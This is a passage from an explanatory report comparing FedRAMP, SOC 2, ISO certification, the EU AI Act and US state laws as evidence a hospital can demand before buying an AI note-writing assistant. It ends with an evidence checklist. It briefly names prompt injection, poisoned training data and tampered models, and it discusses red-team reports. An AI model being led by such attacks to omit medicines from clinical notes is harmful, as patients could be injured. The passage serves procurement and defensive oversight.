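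Class A is meant for pilots with negligible or low risk. Once a service has a federal customer, the company has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class, where SOC 2 earns no credit. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026) rules out reciprocity and acknowledges public concerns about the quality of SOC 2 audits. FedRAMP published it two weeks before the accusations against Delve. This is a good compromise because a small company can show its product to an agency without paying for a full federal assessment, and the agency doesn't have to rely on the audit for anything important.

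FedRAMP also differs from SOC 2 in who chooses the requirements and how often companies update their evidence. SOC 2 lets a company choose most of its own controls, but FedRAMP doesn't. A company applying to FedRAMP has to address the programme's rules with information it has checked within the past seven days. After certification, it must produce quarterly reports listing its accepted vulnerabilities and any major changes (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) also requires companies to include reportable incidents in these reports and publish the date of the next report.

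Buyers outside government can also benefit from FedRAMP's public marketplace. It now shows which outside services each product relies on, how the product uses them and whether they have their own certifications, according to the programme's list of recent changes (FedRAMP, 2026). A SOC 2 report that carves out suppliers may give the hospital much less of this information.

None of this shows how a model behaves when someone attacks it. The seven security indicators required for Class A cover logging, network traffic, staff training, accounts, passwordless login, incident response and information protection. When FedRAMP (2025) began prioritizing some AI services, it asked for business features, separation of customer data, demand from at least five large agencies, a place on a government purchasing schedule and readiness to finish the process quickly, but not for a prompt injection test.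 A veterans' hospital could therefore buy a certified assistant that still omits warfarin from its notes.

An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office partly fills the gap. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. If a high-impact system doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. Agencies must test under realistic conditions, but each agency decides how hard to attack the product.

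### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, in addition to its duties for developers of large general-purpose models. High-risk systems are either intended for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency, or part of products that already need an outside safety check, including many medical devices. An assistant that only drafts notes may fall into neither group, but one that proposes a diagnosis could easily count as a medical device.

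These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards first. Other parts of the Act are already in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also added prohibited practices, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the date those bans took effect.

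Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system and its documentation against the Act. The developer identifies the risks, tests the system, writes the technical file and sets up a quality management system. It then signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark. For most of the listed uses, the developer carries out the whole assessment itself. For a medical device that needs an outside check, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the evidence and can refuse a certificate. National authorities can order either kind of product withdrawn from the market.

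The Act's testing duty lends some support to fixed limits. Developers must test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The vendor's limit of one missing allergy in 100 attempts is such a threshold, though the Act leaves the number to the developer.

High-risk systems must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Robustness means coping with errors and unexpected situations, including users' mistakes. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or outputs. The Act requires developers to address, where appropriate, attacks such as poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not use the term "red teaming" for these systems, but a developer would struggle to show that its product resists malicious inputs without testing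 it against some.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't by itself prove that a system complies with the EU AI Act. If a developer follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't written for the Act and lets an organisation set its own objectives for managing AI, whereas the Act requires each product to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. European standards bodies therefore drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, for the Act.

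The certificate is still useful because the developer can reuse its risk assessments, test plans and monitoring records in the technical file. Separately, a system certified under an EU Cybersecurity Act scheme will be presumed to meet the security requirements the scheme covers, if the Commission recognises the scheme for this purpose. The law can give that certificate more weight because it would concern the product.

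### State laws that reward testing

Some US states offer companies a legal defence if they test their products or follow a recognised framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, is unusual in naming red teaming. It forbids developing or deploying AI intending to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. A company can defend itself if it discovered the violation through feedback, through testing that includes "adversarial testing or red-team testing", or by following a state agency's guidelines. It can also rely on an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised AI risk framework.

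ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify as such a framework, but a certificate alone wouldn't be enough, because the company must also have found the problem through its own review. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 are less likely to qualify because neither is a framework for AI risk.

A red-team report is a written record that a company knew about a failure, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody writes one. The Texas defence makes it safer to look for failures than to ignore them, but the protection is narrow. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. If the assistant accidentally omits warfarin and a patient bleeds, the vendor probably hasn't broken this law, and the defence won't help against the patient's negligence claim.

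Another Texas law, on data breaches, protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages if they run a suitable security programme. For those with at least 100 employees, the law's list of frameworks includes SOC 2 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The note-writing vendor has thirty, so it would have to meet the basic level of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures. Ohio's 2018 law goes further and gives companies a defence to some lawsuits over breaches if their security reasonably conforms to a framework such as ISO/IEC 27001 or FedRAMP. In both states, the protection depends on whether the company followed the framework when the breach occurred, so a certificate helps as evidence but doesn't decide the case.

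Other states have tried similar ideas for AI. Colorado's 2024 AI law combined the two kinds of reward. It offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation, for example through red teaming, and also followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before anyone could use the defence. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists legal defences among the features of Utah's AI legislation. One protects suppliers of mental health chatbots who file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must include testing before launch and regularly afterwards.

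### The hospital's evidence list

The hospital can now decide what to request before it signs the contract for the note-writing assistant. In this example, the hospital is in the United States, and the assistant drafts notes and reads letters but can't order or prescribe anything.

| Document | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Business associate agreement, and proof of one between the vendor and the model developer | Who must protect the transcripts and report a breach? |
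| The hospital's own HIPAA risk analysis and evaluation | What could expose patient data in this hospital, and what will staff do about it? |
| Vendor's written explanation of its FDA status, or its clearance | Can the vendor lawfully sell the product for this use? |
| Type 2 SOC 2 report, with a letter covering the time since it ended | Did the vendor's chosen controls work during the period? |
| ISO certificates and statements of applicability | Does the vendor manage security and AI risks systematically, and is the assistant in scope? |
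| Developer's system card and the vendor's list of suppliers | Which model writes the notes, what are its known weaknesses, and who else handles the data? |
| Red-team report on the finished assistant | How often did each attack succeed, on which version, and after how many independent attempts? |
| Signed release decision | Which failures did the vendor accept, and on what conditions? |
| Results of the hospital's read-only trial | How accurate are the drafts for its own patients and doctors? |
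| Contract terms on limits, model changes, retesting and rollback | What can the hospital enforce if the product changes or fails? |

HIPAA requires the first two items on the list. The hospital has to insist on most of the others, and a small vendor may not have them all. The hospital should choose a proper red-team report over a second ISO certificate, because nothing else on the list covers deliberate attacks on the notes. The record of the release decision is worth requesting, even with sensitive details removed, because a vendor that can't produce one may never have made a decision.

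The hospital should also name the person who can refuse the purchase, since no regulator is likely to refuse it. Its chief medical information officer would be a good choice, and the head of security should be able to block the purchase over data protection. Neither should report to the manager who promised doctors a start date.

Even if every document is in order, the hospital won't know how often someone will try to attack the assistant, or whether an untested attack would work. The hospital also still has to judge how much risk is worth accepting in return for the hours that doctors save.

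The largest gap may be in how doctors review the drafts. The vendor accepted some failures because a warning appears and a doctor reads every draft, but a doctor who has seen 2,000 good drafts may stop reading closely. A trial lasting a few weeks won't reveal this. Every month, the hospital could have a pharmacist compare 50 signed notes with the original letters and record how many medicines are missing even though the assistant flagged them.
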